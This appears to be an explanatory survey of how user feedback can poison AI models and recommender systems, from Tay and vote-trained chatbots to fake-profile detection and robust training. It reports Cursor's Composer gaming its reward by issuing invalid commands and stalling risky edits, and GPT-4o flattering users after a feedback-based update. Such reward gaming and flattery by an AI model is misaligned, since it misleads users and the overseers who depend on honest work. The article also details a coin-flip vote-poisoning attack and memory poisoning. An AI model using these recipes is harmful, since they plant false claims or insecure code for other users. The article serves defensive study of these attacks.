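Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that talked with people on Twitter and other messaging services, on March 23, 2016. The company took it offline about 16 hours later because it was posting racist and misogynistic messages, and apologized that week (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Many of Tay's worst posts involved no learning, although people often cite it as a chatbot that learned bigotry from its users. The Verge searched Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had written, according to its report, reproduced by Zeus News (2016). Tay posted whatever a user wrote after telling it to "repeat after me."

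Other offensive answers came without that command. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's reply linked him to Hitler. Such answers may have come from recent conversations or from the public data Microsoft used before the launch. Within 15 hours, Tay called feminism a cancer and also said it loved feminism, so its users had not taught it a consistent view. According to PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, users skewed Tay's training data through the repeat command. But an early search of Tay's tweets found no case in which it later reused, unprompted, text that users had made it repeat.

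### From a heart reaction to a new model

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta used reactions from users to train its Meta AI chatbot. Users could add a heart to an answer, and did for about 0.1 percent of messages. The researchers collected a million answers, oversampling those with hearts so that they made up 10 percent of the data. They used this data to train a reward model, a second language model that estimates how likely an answer is to receive a heart.

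The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt. The reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models, trained on experts' judgments, did the same for helpfulness and safety.

In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the version trained without hearts. It also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its answers, up from 0.72 percent. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the training had rewarded goodbyes.

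Oversampling helps an attacker because it gives each heart about a hundred times more weight relative to an answer without one. The training data contained about 100,000 hearts, so 1,000 fake ones would have been about 1 percent of the total. Han and colleagues tried filtering out hearts for unsafe answers, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them. A safety reward may do little against a false claim that looks harmless. However, the heart model was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, which would make it hard to plant a particular claim this way.

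### Planting an answer with votes

A company can also train a chatbot on votes without a separate reward model. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could plant false claims in a model trained this way. Their attacker chooses the prompts and the votes but can't write the model's answers, so the model has to produce the false claim before the attacker can vote for it.

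The attacker gets the model to state a false claim by asking it to flip a coin. The prompt tells it to reply that a wag, a made-up animal, lives in the African jungle if the coin lands heads, and that no such species exists if it lands tails. The attacker upvotes the first answer and downvotes the second, and the company later trains the model on all users' votes.

The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which works with single up or down votes. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, it computes

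$$r(x,y)=\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

and minimizes

$$1-\sigma\left(f\beta\left[r(x,y)-z_0\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is that probability before training. The vote $f$ is 1 or −1, $\beta$ is a constant, and $z_0$ measures how far the model has changed overall. The loss falls when upvoted answers become more likely and downvoted ones less likely.

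The coin flip makes each vote as effective as possible. If the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the attacker votes on every answer, the average push toward the false answer at the start of training is proportional to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.25 for a fair coin but about 0.01 if the model gives the false answer once in a hundred tries. In practice, the prompt produced the false answer 47 percent of the time with the model Qwen 2.5-7B, 68 percent with Zephyr-7B and 43 percent with the much stronger GPT-5.

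Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr on 2,000 rated answers, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then questioned the model without mentioning a coin flip. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer.

| Planted behavior | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about a fictional animal | 65% | no effect |
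| False financial news | 81% | no effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the false answer 5 percent of the time for the animal and 34 percent for the news. The insecure code switched off the check that a program is connecting to the genuine website.

People mostly ask chatbots open questions, so the last column matters more. With free answers, the animal and news attacks had no effect even when the attacker cast 2,000 of the 5,000 votes. In a preliminary test where the attacker cast 5,000 of 10,000 votes, the model gave planted answers 16 percent of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that making a model prefer something it already does sometimes, such as writing insecure code, is easier than making it accept a new fact.

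The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share of the total. In the two-answer test on financial news, 100 poisoned votes had a statistically significant effect, and the model still chose the false answer 73 percent of the time after the researchers added 10,000 ordinary votes. They suggest that the ordinary votes did little to cancel the attack because they pushed the model in unrelated directions. On a real service, other people would also vote on answers about the stock market, so an attacker would probably have more success with a subject that few people ask about, just as fake ratings work best on films with few genuine ratings.

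The attack was much weaker with DPO, another common method, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The reported effect was 11 percent in the two-answer test and 5 percent in free-form answers, although the paper describes this as comparable to the effect with KTO.

The experiments simulated a company's training process instead of attacking a live service. The paper's appendix describes a script that pairs prompts with prepared answers, so the full sequence of chatting, voting and retraining remains untested, as do vote limits, filters and a separate reward model like Meta's. Hillel and colleagues note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. A simple safeguard would be to discard votes on prompts that dictate the answer, such as the coin-flip prompt, which contains the whole false claim.

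### Coding assistants that train on live users

Cursor, a code editor, trains its models on users' reactions within hours. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the method with a simplified reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

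$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25$$

so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept at least a quarter of the time. In 2025, a new version took 1.5 to 2 hours to release and gather data for the next update. The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28 percent more often.

With this reward, a few fake acceptances could matter in a rare situation. Suppose the model has shown an insecure suggestion 100 times to people using an obscure programming library, and they accepted it 20 times. The average reward is −0.05, so training discourages the suggestion. Seven fake acceptances would raise the acceptance rate to 27 out of 107, just above a quarter, and training would start to favor it. If the model had shown the suggestion 100,000 times with the same acceptance rate, the attacker would need about 6,670 fake acceptances. Cursor's real reward is more complicated,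 and the attacker would first have to get the model to make the suggestion.

Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on a set of standard tests. Each update uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, because individual reactions are too noisy to learn from. A few fake reactions would be a tiny share of this data.

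The model still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. It also began putting off risky edits by asking questions, which staff noticed because the overall share of edits fell. Monitoring such averages would be less likely to reveal an attack that affects only one library.

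### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

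The votes in this episode came from ordinary users, not attackers, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The episode shows that votes can help change a major chatbot for everyone, but it gives little evidence of how many votes an attacker would need.

OpenAI's pre-release checks failed to stop the update. It did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but the company had no release test for flattery. Users' votes had helped cause the flattery, so a trial judged partly by those votes was unlikely to reveal it. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on April 28, and the process took about 24 hours.

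OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That change could also make fake votes harder to produce, since an attacker might have to keep accounts active for weeks.

### Learning from conversations

Newer methods use what people write as well as the buttons they press. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) trains personal agents while people use them, using signals such as corrections and repeated questions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains models on users' follow-up messages. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that deployed models rarely receive numerical rewards and mostly get feedback as text.

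Written feedback could give an attacker more control than votes, because a written correction can state what the model should have said, while a vote can only reward an answer the model has already given. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) aims to apply each lesson only to the kinds of task that the feedback supports. If this works, it might also limit how many kinds of task a malicious correction affects.

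Feedback can mislead a model even without an attacker. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes chat logs in which a user praised a chatbot for answers that broke its safety rules. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small language models every night on the tasks that a separate program judged successful based on simulated users' reactions. One version of this program mistook polite thanks for success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night's training. In a customer-service test where customers couldn't see the outcome, 80 percent of the examples chosen for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Fake users could give the same misleading thanks on purpose.

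### Memory shared between users

One user can also influence an assistant's answers to others without any training. Some workplace assistants save facts from a group's conversations in a shared memory and consult it later. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that a message from any member, or from a hijacked account, can then affect the answers others receive. Such an attack could take a single message instead of hundreds of votes, but it reaches only people who share the memory.

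If the assistant keeps a separate memory for each user, the attacker has to plant text in something the assistant will read, such as a web page or an email. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes this route as more realistic than earlier attacks that required access to the memory itself or to the victim's account. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve memories more aggressively were easier to exploit. Existing defenses against malicious instructions hidden in text did not cover these attacks.

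### When vote poisoning works and how to stop it

An attacker can poison a chatbot through votes only if the company trains a shared model on them. This is most feasible when the model already gives the answer the attacker wants fairly often and few genuine users vote on the subject. The attack fails if the company trains a separate model for each user or removes the attacker's votes before training.

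Limits on votes raise the number of accounts required. If $m$ poisoned votes must reach the training data, the company accepts at most $c$ votes per account, and it trains on a random fraction $q$ of them, the attacker needs about

$$n=\frac{m}{cq}$$

accounts. For 100 votes and a limit of five per account, that is 20 accounts if the company uses every vote and 2,000 if it uses 1 percent. The limit offers little protection if accounts are easy to open.

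A company can also judge how reliable each account is. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), half the users deliberately mislabeled messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier trained on all the labels was wrong 31 percent of the time. Removing all of those users' data reduced the error rate to 8 percent. This is the best case, because it assumes the company knows which users are mislabeling messages on purpose. An attacker who gives honest feedback most of the time would be harder to identify.

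*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching for accounts that vote unusually often, sudden changes in ratings from one region, and votes at regular intervals. These checks would catch a crude script more easily than a hundred votes spread over several weeks.

Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) showed in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that feedback can be manipulated even when everyone casts the same number of votes. In their study, an organizer chose which people judged which chatbot answers. Each person judged three answers honestly, and each answer received three judgments. In one test, assigning answers to people based on their past judgments raised the share of new answers that the trained model flagged as unsafe from 16 to 72 percent. In another, the share rose only from 0 to 5 percent. Fake users don't control such assignments, but they can choose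 what to vote on, so an audit should count votes per person and also check whether a few accounts supply most of the votes on one subject.

Mathematical guarantees are still limited. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a single dishonest rater can, in the worst case, make the trained model arbitrarily worse. In the example behind the proof, the rater exaggerates a preference about something that doesn't matter to anyone. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops a way to certify how well a learning system withstands an attacker who adapts as the system learns. Its test on human feedback used a linear reward model, which is much simpler than a full chatbot.

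Delaying a release helps only if the company runs the right tests. When Hillel and colleagues put poisoned examples directly into the training data, the model chose the planted claim 97 percent of the time in the two-answer test. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. Bursztein's comparison of old and new models would be more likely to reveal such an attack if it focused on subjects where a few accounts cast most of the votes. If the company found a planted answer, it could delete those votes and retrain before releasing the model.

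## Detecting fake profiles from their ratings

An operator who finds fake profiles before training can leave them out of the data. The oldest detectors use only ratings, not signals such as shared devices. They look for patterns that are rare among genuine users but arise when an attacker builds profiles to promote or demote one item with few accounts.

### Statistics for a single profile

In 2005, Chirita, Nejdl and Zamfir proposed a statistic called rating deviation from mean agreement, or RDMA. For a user $u$ who has rated $n_u$ items, it is

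$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{n_u}\sum_i\frac{|r_{u,i}-\bar r_i|}{m_i}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $m_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $m_i$ gives more weight to disagreements about obscure items, which are the easiest to push. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, tested RDMA alongside two variants. WDA leaves out the division by $n_u$, so it adds up the deviations instead of averaging them. WDMA divides by $m_i^2$ instead of $m_i$, which gives obscure items even more weight.

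Suppose a film has ten genuine ratings that average 2. A fake profile gives it a 5. The profile also rates 49 other films, which have 100 ratings each, and its ratings are half a point away from their averages. A genuine user rates 50 such films, and those ratings are 0.8 points away from the averages.

| Profile | RDMA | WDMA |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 0.0080 | 0.00008 |
| Fake profile, alone | 0.0099 | 0.00050 |
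| Fake profile, one of ten | 0.0064 | 0.00012 |

A lone fake profile has a higher RDMA and WDMA than the genuine user. Ten fake profiles raise the target's average to 3.5 and double its number of ratings, so each fake rating deviates less from the average and receives less weight. Each fake profile then has a lower RDMA than the genuine user, and only its WDMA is still higher.

Chirita and colleagues also measured each profile's average similarity to its nearest neighbors, since profiles from one template tend to resemble one another. Williams added the difference between a profile's length and the average length. Other statistics are designed to detect particular templates and rely on a guess about which item is the target. Filler variance measures how closely the remaining ratings follow the items' averages, as they do in an average profile. The target–filler gap is the difference between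 the mean of a profile's top ratings and the mean of its other ratings. A segment profile consists of 5s and 1s, so its gap is 4, the largest possible. Target focus measures how often other profiles have the same suspected target.

Williams compared these statistics by information gain, which is how much each one reduces the uncertainty about whether a profile is fake. At an attack size of 5 percent, the initial uncertainty is about 0.276 bits. The table converts his results on MovieLens 100K into percentages of that amount.

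| Statistic | Random | Average | Bandwagon | Segment | Love/hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 97% | 97% | 97% | 98% | 97% |
| WDMA | 90% | 86% | 90% | 83% | 89% |
| RDMA | 87% | 83% | 87% | 87% | 90% |
| Similarity to 450 neighbors | 58% | 42% | 65% | 65% | 56% |
| Similarity to 2 neighbors | 37% | 64% | 37% | 77% | 77% |
| Filler variance | 36% | 34% | 36% | 81% | 73% |
| Target–filler gap | 47% | 69% | 48% | 100% | 100% |
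| Target focus | 70% | 67% | 63% | 64% | 97% |

Profile length detects fake profiles well partly because half of the tested filler sizes were at least 40 percent of the catalog, or about 670 films, and few people rate that many. The target–filler gap completely separates segment and love/hate profiles from genuine ones. Filler variance performs worst on average-attack profiles, the type it was designed to detect.

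### Combining the statistics

Williams trained a classifier on 15 such statistics, using half of the MovieLens data with simulated attacks added, and tested it on the other half. At an attack size of 1 percent, it easily caught random and bandwagon profiles of any length. It was less reliable on average and segment profiles that rated only 3 percent of the catalog, or about 50 films. At an attack size of 0.5 percent, it missed most short segment profiles.

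Segment profiles closely resemble one another, so larger attacks made them easier to catch. But recall for the average, random and bandwagon templates fell slowly as attacks grew, because the fake ratings changed what looked normal.

Williams also found that simple changes to fake profiles made them harder to detect. For average-attack profiles with few filler ratings, either adding a little random noise to those ratings or shifting them all up or down together reduced the detector's recall by more than 37 percent. Rating the target item 4 instead of 5 hardly helped the attacker avoid detection.

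In Williams's tests without a detector, the noisy and shifted profiles moved predictions almost as far as the originals. This weakens his argument that attackers who depart from known templates lose effectiveness and must launch larger attacks, which are easier to notice.

Detection was weakest on short profiles, but reducing the similarity between users with fewer than 50 films in common helped make up for this. With both in place, a 1 percent attack shifted predictions by at most 0.06 points, compared with 0.86 on the basic user-based system. Williams warned that the change might work less well against profiles filled with popular films.

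### Base rates

The classifier wrongly removed about 3 percent of genuine profiles. That sounds low, but genuine profiles far outnumber fake ones. If a share $\pi$ of accounts is fake, and a detector has recall $\rho$ and flags a share $\varphi$ of genuine users, its precision is

$$\frac{\pi\rho}{\pi\rho+(1-\pi)\varphi}$$

Suppose 1 percent of a million accounts are fake. A detector with 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false-positive rate flags 9,500 of the 10,000 fakes and 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine users. Its precision is 49 percent, so just over half of the flagged accounts belong to genuine users. If only 0.1 percent of accounts were fake, precision would fall to 9 percent. To reach 90 percent precision when 1 percent of accounts are fake, the detector would have to flag no more than about one genuine user in 940.

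If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, both tests would flag 9,025 fakes and only 99 genuine users. The mistakes are rarely independent, because a user with unusual habits may look suspicious to both tests.

### Whom false positives affect

In Williams's experiment, mistakenly removing some genuine profiles hardly affected average accuracy. Without any attack, the mean absolute error rose from 0.7742 to 0.7772, a difference that was not statistically significant.

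That average can hide a larger loss for a few people. Williams points out that collaborative filtering helps people with unusual tastes by finding others who share them. But those users are likely to look suspicious. Someone who loves an obscure film that most viewers disliked will have a high RDMA, and a prolific reviewer will have an unusual profile length. If the system ignores their ratings, people with similar tastes lose some of their best neighbors.

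The harm from flagging a genuine user by mistake also depends on what the operator does next. If it only leaves the user's ratings out of training, the user can still use the site and receive recommendations. Closing the account does much more harm, so it requires stronger evidence.

### Principal components

Mehta's *Unsupervised Shilling Detection for Collaborative Filtering* (2007) criticized existing detectors for having low precision and needing large amounts of training data. Mehta developed two methods that need no labeled profiles. The better known one, which he extended with Wolfgang Nejdl, uses principal component analysis, a way of finding the main patterns of variation in a table.

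The method first standardizes each user's ratings, then calculates the covariance between every pair of users. The eigenvectors of this covariance matrix, called principal components, describe patterns that many users share. If $v_{k,u}$ is user $u$'s entry in component $k$, the suspicion score is based on

$$d_u=\sum_{k=1}^{3}v_{k,u}^2$$

and the users with the smallest values are the suspects. Fake profiles from one template vary together, but they have little in common with the broad tastes that dominate the first components. They therefore lie close to zero on all three.

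A simplified case with one component shows why. Suppose 1,000 genuine users have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, ten fake profiles have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, and the two groups are uncorrelated. The genuine group's largest eigenvalue is $1+999(0.1)=100.9$, and the fake group's is $1+9(0.5)=5.5$. The first component therefore describes only genuine users, and every fake profile scores zero. With 250 fake profiles, the fake group's eigenvalue would be 125.5, so the first component would describe only the fake profiles, and the genuine users would score zero and look suspicious.

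The operator must also decide how many users to flag. Shams and Leith (2023) used the method as a baseline in *Attack Detection Using Item Vector Shift in Matrix Factorisation Recommenders* and flagged the top 10 percent. If the attack size is 1 percent, at least nine of every ten flagged users are genuine. They also note that the method can't accurately detect attacks with varied profiles, because it relies on fake profiles being unusually similar.

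### Partly labeled data and group detectors

Semi-supervised detectors need only a few labeled profiles. Semi-SAD, a 2011 detector listed in the survey *Shilling attacks against recommender systems* (Gunes, Kaleli and colleagues, 2014), trains a simple probabilistic classifier on the labeled profiles, estimates how likely each unlabeled profile is to be fake, and retrains on those estimates. In general form, this approach maximizes

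$$\sum_{u\in L}\ln p(x_u,y_u)+\lambda\sum_{u\in U}\ln\sum_{y}p(x_u,y)$$

where $x_u$ is a profile's statistics, $y_u$ is its label, $L$ and $U$ are the labeled and unlabeled users, and $\lambda$ limits the influence of the unlabeled ones. The approach can adapt to a new disguise if the first classifier finds it somewhat suspicious. If the disguised profiles look genuine at first, retraining can reinforce the mistake.

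Group detectors look for accounts that work together. Su and colleagues designed one for groups whose members divide the targets among themselves. It adds to each user's weight $w_i$ for item $i$ the weights of similar items:

$$w_i'=w_i+\sum_{j\ne i}w_j\,\text{sim}(i,j)$$

Suppose one member has rated only target A and another only target B. They have no rated items in common, so their similarity is zero. If other members' ratings give the two targets a similarity of 0.8, the two members' weights on A and B become (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and their cosine similarity rises to 0.98. The detector then clusters the users and removes large, closely related groups.

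In Su and colleagues' film experiment, removing the users their detector flagged reduced the mean absolute error by about 0.04, whether the fake users rated all the targets or only half of them. They did not report precision or recall. Removing genuine users with unusual tastes could also have lowered the error, so the improvement doesn't show how many fakes the detector found.

Looking for a shared target can greatly reduce false positives. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier detector, DeR-TIA, that combines rating deviations with an analysis of possible targets. In the million-account example, suppose 475 of the flagged fakes promote the same book, and one genuine user in a thousand has given it five stars. Keeping only the flagged accounts that gave it five stars would leave those 475 fakes and about ten of the 9,900 wrongly flagged genuine users. This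 works less well for a best-seller, which many genuine users have rated highly.

Genuine users sometimes coordinate too. In 2008, many video game players gave *Spore* low ratings on Amazon to protest the game's copy protection. A group detector could wrongly flag such a protest as an attack, since ratings alone don't show whether one person controls the accounts.

### Watching items instead of users

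An operator can also look for sudden changes in an item's ratings. Williams adapted control charts, which factories use to detect faults in production. He grouped films by popularity and average rating, then flagged any film whose average was outside

$$\bar X\pm\frac{3\bar S}{\sqrt{n-0.5}}$$

where $\bar X$ is the group's average rating, $\bar S$ is the typical standard deviation of a film's ratings, and $n$ is the average number of ratings per film.

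In one group, films had about 31 ratings each and an average of 2.61. If the standard deviation is 1.1, the chart's upper limit is 3.2, and a typical film crosses it after 11 fake five-star ratings. In another group, films had about 246 ratings each and an average of 3.82. The upper limit there is 4.03, and a typical film crosses it after 54 fake ratings. This helps explain why the method had low precision and recall for small attacks on well-liked films with many ratings. The chart can also flag an obscure film just because it is better than others in its group.

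Williams also tested a version that compares an item's ratings in each three-day period with its earlier history. Shams and Leith point out that such methods assume a short attack and give results that depend on the length of the period.

Their own detector looks at an item's vector in a matrix factorization model. If a block of new ratings $y$ comes from users whose vectors form the columns of $X$, the item's vector changes from $V$ to $\hat V$, where

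$$\hat V-V=A^{-1}X\left(I+X^\top A^{-1}X\right)^{-1}\left(y-X^\top V\right)$$

Here $A$ summarizes the vectors of earlier raters. The last factor is the difference between the new ratings and the model's predictions, so ratings close to those predictions move the vector very little.

In the earlier example with vectors of length one, two genuine ratings gave the target the number 1.33. A fake user with the number 2 then rated it 5, which changed the target's number by 0.67. A rating of 3 from the same user, close to the predicted 2.67, would have changed it by only 0.10. If the target had started with 20 genuine ratings instead of two, the fake 5 would also have changed it by only 0.10. The attack would then be harder to detect but less harmful.

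The detector chooses a cluster of users as a reference point and measures its distance from the item's vector. It rejects any block of ratings that increases this distance by more than 0.07. The system removes only the rejected ratings from training and leaves the accounts open.

Shams and Leith tested their detector on MovieLens and Netflix data and reported higher precision than existing detectors, including when fake users rated the target 4 instead of 5. But the detector needs 20 to 25 genuine ratings from each cluster, so it can't protect new items. The tests also used blocks of ratings that were entirely fake or entirely genuine, whereas an attacker could mix a few fake ratings into a stream of genuine ones.

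### Graph detectors

Graph detectors link users who rated the same items or behaved similarly. A graph neural network then updates each user's vector $h_u$ from those of the user's neighbors:

$$h_u'=f\left(W\,\frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v\in N(u)}h_v\right)$$

where $N(u)$ is the set of neighbors, $W$ is a matrix of learned weights and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. After several rounds, members of a closely connected group tend to have similar vectors, which a classifier or clustering method can use to find them.

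The links are most useful when the target is obscure. Suppose 58 fake accounts rate an item that has 20 genuine ratings. For each fake account, 74 percent of the other users who rated the item are also fake. If the item had 2,000 genuine ratings, that share would be under 3 percent, and averaging over the neighbors would mostly mix the fakes with genuine users.

Li, Zhou and colleagues tested two graph methods, GAGE and DGA-MFCA. GAGE uses a graph to represent each user as a vector, then clusters the vectors. DGA-MFCA combines two graphs to look for coordinated behavior. Neither detected fake profiles consistently. On MovieLens 1M, GAGE caught every bandwagon profile but none of the profiles from the random attack or the optimized attack CLeaR. DGA-MFCA caught every random profile on that dataset but none on news or clothing data.

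### SemanticShield

A language model can check whether the items in a profile make sense together. SemanticShield first selects suspicious users with two tests that need little computation. One flags profiles that closely resemble another profile after principal component analysis has compressed the data, and the other flags profiles with a high share of unpopular items. A language model then uses the titles and descriptions of the items in each suspicious profile to assess whether the items could reflect a real person's interests.

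Li, Zhou and colleagues first had Llama 3 70B rate each profile from 1 to 5. They then used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. They rewarded it for correct labels, clear reasoning and consistent answers, and penalized it more for missing a fake than for wrongly flagging a genuine user.

They tested it on MovieLens 1M, the news dataset MIND and Amazon clothing reviews, with an attack size of 1 percent. The six attacks were random and bandwagon profiles, PoisonRec, CLeaR and two other learned attacks. Each cell in the table gives average recall, the false-positive rate and the precision that these rates imply at that attack size. CBS is a detector that spreads suspicion from user to user.

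| Detector | MovieLens 1M | News | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 21% / 16.8% / 1% | 34% / 44.2% / 1% | 26% / 31.7% / 1% |
| CBS | 95% / 1.6% / 37% | 86% / 1.7% / 34% | 77% / 1.8% / 30% |
| GAGE | 40% / 24.9% / 2% | 83% / 5.3% / 14% | 89% / 6.5% / 12% |
| DGA-MFCA | 59% / 10.1% / 6% | 81% / 17.1% / 5% | 65% / 7.7% / 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93% / 0.7% / 56% | 86% / 1.0% / 47% | 92% / 2.3% / 29% |
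| SemanticShield | 100% / 0.07% / 93% | 99% / 0.24% / 81% | 99.7% / 0.51% / 66% |

The principal-component method was hardly more precise than flagging users at random. On MovieLens, it caught three quarters of the bandwagon profiles but none of those from the four learned attacks. SemanticShield was by far the most precise, although about one in three users it flagged in the clothing data would be genuine.

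SemanticShield also detected 97 to 100 percent of the profiles from GOAT and FedRecAttack, two attacks not included in its training, with false-positive rates of at most 0.51 percent. However, all of its recall figures are consistent with tests that contained only 60 fake profiles, whereas 1 percent of the 50,000 users in the news data would be 500. If the news test compared 60 fakes with 50,000 genuine users, SemanticShield's precision was about 33 percent instead of 81 percent.

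The study measured SemanticShield's effect on recommendations by their overall accuracy, which the attacks had barely reduced. On MovieLens, the share of test items that appeared in users' top 50 fell from 34.65 to 34.34 percent under attack and recovered to 34.50 percent with SemanticShield. On the news data, the share was slightly lower with SemanticShield than under attack without it. These figures don't show whether SemanticShield kept the target items off users' lists.

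### Why simulated attacks make detectors look better

Most detectors learn from fake profiles that researchers generated. The test profiles often come from the same programs, so a detector can do well by recognizing patterns those programs produce. Li, Zhou and colleagues gave every fake user the average number of interactions for genuine users, which is about 166 films on MovieLens 1M. The language model could have learned to recognize lists of that length, which would also help it detect attacks it hadn't been trained on if they used the same number.

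Training data also contain far more fakes than a platform is likely to have. Fake profiles made up 10.5 percent of Williams's training data and half of SemanticShield's. The extra fakes help a model learn, but they can also make it flag too many genuine profiles when fakes are rarer.

Real spam can give a detector far fewer ratings to examine. In the Yelp and Amazon data that Shrestha and colleagues studied, the average user had rated fewer than two items, whereas even Williams's shortest profiles, which were the hardest to detect, contained about 50 ratings. Similarity to neighbors, filler variance and a language model's check for consistent interests are of little use for a profile with one rating.

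Attackers can also design profiles to avoid a known detector. The two statistical checks that Aiolli and colleagues tested caught at least 84 percent of template profiles but no more than 10 percent of those copied from genuine users. A copied profile would probably also pass a language model's check for coherence, since almost all of its items reflect a real person's interests. Agent systems such as AGAS can change their accounts' behavior during an attack.

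A more convincing test would train a detector on some kinds of attack and evaluate it on others, including copied profiles and reviews known to have been purchased, with different profile lengths. It would also use a realistic share of fake profiles and report precision as well as recall.

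## Recommenders that limit what fake profiles can do

Some fake profiles will get past any detector, so other defenses limit the harm they can do. Designers can change how the model learns from ratings or cap the influence of each account. Some of these methods have a proven limit on the damage fake profiles can do.

### Capping each rating's pull

With squared-error loss, a rating's pull on the model grows with its distance from the prediction. A fake 5 for a film that everyone else dislikes therefore pulls hardest of all. Robust statistics offers losses that limit this pull. For a gap $e$ between a rating and its prediction, the Huber loss is

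$$\rho(e)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12e^2 & \text{if }|e|\le c\\[2pt] c|e|-\tfrac12c^2 & \text{if }|e|>c\end{cases}$$

The slope of this loss never exceeds $c$, so a rating more than $c$ stars from the model's prediction affects the fit no more than one exactly $c$ stars away. *Robust collaborative filtering* (Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl, 2007) applied losses of this kind to matrix factorization.

In the simplest case, the model has one number per item and predicts it for everyone. Suppose ten genuine users rate a film 2 and four fake users rate it 5. Minimizing squared error gives the average, 2.86. The Huber loss with $c=1$ gives 2.4, where the genuine users' ten pulls of 0.4 balance the fake users' four pulls of 1. With eleven fake users, squared error gives 3.57 and the Huber loss gives 4.09, because the fakes now outnumber the genuine raters and the loss caps the pull of the genuine ratings instead.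 The protection is therefore weakest for obscure items, which have few genuine raters and are the easiest to push.

The cap also reduces the influence of honest minority ratings when there is no attack. If eight people rate a film 2 and two others honestly rate it 5, the cap lowers the prediction from 2.6 to 2.25, because the loss treats honest disagreement the same way as manipulation.

*Attack resistant collaborative filtering* (Mehta and Nejdl, 2008) presents VarSelect SVD, which combines matrix factorization with Mehta's principal-component detector to limit the influence of suspicious profiles. The method's protection depends on that detector, which performed poorly in the SemanticShield tests.

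### How trust weighting can help an attacker

A nearest-neighbor system can give more weight to users whose ratings have accurately predicted other people's. *Is Trust Robust?* (O'Donovan and Smyth, 2006) tested a version that gives each user a separate trust score for each item. The system predicts everyone else's rating of the item from that user's rating alone, and the trust score is the share of predictions that come close enough.

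Fake profiles that push the same item predict one another perfectly. Suppose 20 genuine users dislike a film and 40 fake users give it a 5. Each fake user correctly predicts the other 39 fakes and none of the genuine users, so its trust score is $39/59=0.66$. Each genuine user correctly predicts only the other 19 genuine users, so its trust score is 0.32. The system then gives the fakes more weight than it would without the trust scores.

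O'Donovan and Smyth used average profiles to push *Toy Story* on MovieLens. At an attack size of 15 percent, the standard algorithm's prediction rose by 0.8 points, and the trust-weighted algorithm's prediction rose by twice as much. Computing trust only from users known to be genuine reduced the rise to 0.2. A real operator doesn't know which users are genuine, so the researchers also computed trust from 100 randomly chosen users, and the prediction rose by about 0.6.

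Without an attack, trust weighting reduced the prediction error by 22 percent, so an operator who tested only accuracy would have reason to adopt it. The versions that computed trust from fewer users reduced the error by less.

### Training against simulated attacks

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes an attack might cause. The usual version doesn't simulate fake profiles. It shifts the vectors of users and items directly and minimizes

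$$L(\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta+\Delta)$$

where $\theta$ contains the vectors, $\Delta$ is the shift and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term. The model must still rank items well after the most harmful shift of size $\varepsilon$. A large $\varepsilon$ gives more protection but can worsen recommendations for users whom no attack would have affected.

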